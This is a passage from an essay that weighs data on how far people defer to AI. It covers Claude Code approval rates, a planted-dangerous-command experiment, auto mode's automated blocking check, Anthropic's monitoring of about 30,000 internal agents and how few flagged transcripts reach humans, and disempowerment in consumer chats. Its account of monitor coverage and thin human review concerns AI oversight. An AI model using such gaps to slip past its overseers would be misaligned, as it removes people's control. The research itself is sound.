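Claude also stops to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic counts this as a kind of oversight. These questions are useful, but they let the system help decide when a person has a say, as happened when the council let its system sort routine questions from important ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

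Anthropic examined 998,481 separate actions from its business customers' use of AI. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper limit. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex.

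The low figure for irreversible actions is less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic judges reversibility one action at a time, while people's power to take decisions back depends on what they can still do themselves after thousands of such actions. For example, a programmer may be able to undo every change an agent made to her files and still be unable to write the program herself.

### Approval by habit

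Moving away from approving each action would matter more if people had been good at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the requests Claude Code makes. That figure alone is little evidence that they review badly, because most requests are harmless. Justice Kagan made a similar point about how rarely the FCC changed its adviser's projections.

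In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

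Within one sitting, the testers seem to have formed something like the entrenched habit that Quigley feared, though tiredness could explain part of the decline. They also had less to lose than people working on their own code, but they knew someone was assessing them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic ran the study to support auto mode, a replacement for these requests in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so a tester and the check together would have stopped 943.

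This case fits the normal justification thesis very well. Users have reason not to wreck their own projects, and by these figures they avoid doing so far better when they leave the check to auto mode. Many had already stopped checking. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off entirely, so for some users auto mode adds a safeguard where there was none.

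People now hand over the checking as well as the work. The defence of full deferral relied on people continuing to judge the system for themselves. Someone who leaves the checking to a second system from the same company keeps less of that judgement, and she may not have chosen to do so. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set a different default. On 22 October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users get a notice and can switch back, but someone who never changes the setting has hardly chosen her authority in the way Raz's argument about self-reliance requires.

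More encouragingly, users in the same report reject 39 per cent of the time when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan instead of a single action. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with, but users who routinely approve individual commands do seem to exercise judgement when the question is large enough and concerns what they want. The council's officers might likewise keep more control by debating ten plans than by initialling a thousand drafts.

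In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management studies, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too high an error rate, and they expect the answer to depend on the task. They also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They worry about AI agents passing instructions down a long chain in this way, and propose building agents that stop when a request is ambiguous and either challenge it or ask a person to verify it.

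The vendor's experiment suggests that such requests would have to be rare, because a person answering her fifty-first of the day has probably begun to accept some kinds without question.

### A company that delegates its own research

According to Anthropic figures reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

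Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, on which "leads" is level 4. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human in the loop. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or higher, and Anthropic placed no area at level 5. "Leads" is therefore close to delegation as the earlier sections used the term, though people still set the task and, by Anthropic's account, supervise it.

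Anthropic rated its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A company may overstate such a figure to make its AI look advanced to buyers, or understate it to look restrained when facing calls for regulation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, which would let them check the rating. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is hard to attribute to rating error alone, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

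Human supervision of AI agents can be spread very thin. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor reviewed every action before it took effect. In August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Business Today reported that only one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged, so people reading escalated cases saw at most about one transcript in a million.

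Staff also supervise agents in the course of ordinary work, by directing them and reviewing their output. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Suppose a change once took eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, review goes from a fifth of the total time to two thirds, even though it takes no longer than before. As AI speeds up the other steps, the remaining human step takes up a larger share of the time, which makes it the obvious next one to hand over.

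This is one way deferrals could accumulate, as the accumulation premise claims, without anyone being weak-willed. It also fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry that those who keep strict oversight will lose out to competitors, although we can't tell from one leading company what most firms will do.

The figures don't establish whether Anthropic could take back the work it has handed to AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people in depth, and found both hope and concern about their changing work. Repeating the survey and interviews now, and asking staff to do some of their old tasks without AI, would show more about control than a finer scale of automation would.

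### Deferral in private life

For personal decisions, the largest study is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models screened and rated the conversations so that nobody had to read them. In a validation sample, over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

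The researchers looked for three dangers: a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, the user might delegate moral judgements to the AI, or she might delegate actions that ought to express her values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 per cent of conversations.

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. So the danger is greatest on the matters where the independence condition is hardest to meet. In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

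Some people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because they could detect regret only if a user expressed it to Claude in the same conversation.

We can learn little about abdication from these low rates, because of how the researchers define disempowerment. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't match her values. Deferring doesn't count by itself, and losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see the world accurately or act on what she values. Someone who handed over all hundred kinds of decision to a system that worked faithfully from her own values might not count as disempowered.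 The defender of full deferral would approve of that definition, but a reader who values authorship or the ability to take decisions back for its own sake would need a different measure.

In the conversations in the data that come closest to abdication, people compulsively consulted Claude about medicine, parenting, work and daily routine, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Some said they couldn't make decisions without it. Many had dismissed other sources of help or had none, so their reliance on Claude may have resulted from a crisis rather than caused it.

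In conversations that users submitted with feedback, the share with moderate or severe danger appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain it. Users also gave the conversations with this level of danger a thumbs-up more often than average, and the researchers say people may simply like to defer. If so, customer satisfaction is a poor way to detect a growing loss of control, and a company that trained its models on approval would have little reason to discourage deference.

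### What experts expect

Where measurements are lacking, researchers can ask experts. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

The five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Loss of human agency was not among them, although competitive dynamics and centralised power are close to the dangers that Kulveit et al. and Davidson described.

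On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. Catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these averages of opinion as real-world frequencies. The scale also suits sudden harms better than slow ones. For example, a town that handed its affairs to an AI system over twenty years, while its roads improved every year, would score very low on it.

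### Measuring the total

None of these studies measures what share of their decisions people defer to AI across their whole lives, or whether they could take those decisions back. The studies analyze individual conversations, turns, actions or research tasks. Even a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered some 235,000 people, so it averaged fewer than two sessions per person. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed each transcript separately to protect privacy. A company's records also contain only the decisions that people bring to its product, so they can't show what people still decide without it.

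A study of the total would have to start with people instead. Suppose researchers recruited 2,000 volunteers. Each would begin by listing the areas of her life in which she makes decisions, rating how much she cares about deciding each one herself, and making some test decisions without AI. The researchers could score decisions in some areas directly, for instance by whether she finds the cheapest electricity tariff. In other areas, they could only ask how well her choice served aims she had written down beforehand.

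Each volunteer's phone would ask her at random moments what her last decision concerned and whether she, another person or an AI system had settled it. Asking her once a year how much she defers would be easier but less reliable. On a related point, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites its own research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys about the effects of AI on research. About 96 answers, or 24 days at four questions a day, would be enough to estimate one person's share of deferred decisions to within 10 percentage points. Repeating this each year would show whether the share grows. If the researchers also gave a randomly chosen half of the volunteers a free AI system for money matters only, they could see whether deferring on money leads people to defer on health or friendship.

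To test whether people can take decisions back from AI, the researchers would randomly assign volunteers to go without it for a fortnight in one area, go without it in every area, or carry on as usual. To detect a fall in unaided accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent, they would need about 360 scored decisions from before and 360 from after. Someone who put off every hard choice until the fortnight ended would not have taken those decisions back, so the researchers should record delays as well as mistakes.

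Comparing one area with all of them would be the most informative part. The *k*²/80 curve was based on the assumption that losses compound when a person hands over connected decisions. If people managed well without AI in any single area but badly without it in all of them, that would be the first evidence that control shrinks faster than the number of deferrals grows. If they did equally well both ways, the case for the cumulative test would be much weaker, at least as far as ability goes. Losses of authorship might still compound in ways that no accuracy test would detect.

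A council would be easier to study, since it already keeps records of its decisions. Researchers could log who drafted each decision, who could have changed it, and how much money or how many residents it affected, so that the budget counted for more than library hours. They could then plant errors in the system's drafts, as the vendor did with dangerous commands, and withdraw them before they took effect. The share that officers caught would replace the 80 per cent assumed in the earlier examples. Planting errors both early and late in a long day's drafts would show how much of the checking is habit. A few services chosen at random could also run without the system for a month each year.

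The study should also record which AI system each volunteer and council uses, because every individual result could look healthy even if most people in the town relied on the same system.

One problem is that the tests would give people practice. A person who spends two weeks every year making her own decisions may keep skills that everyone else is losing, and officers who know that some errors are planted will read more carefully. The researchers would need another group that they tested only at the beginning and the end, several years apart, and even the first test would remind those people that they might have to manage alone.
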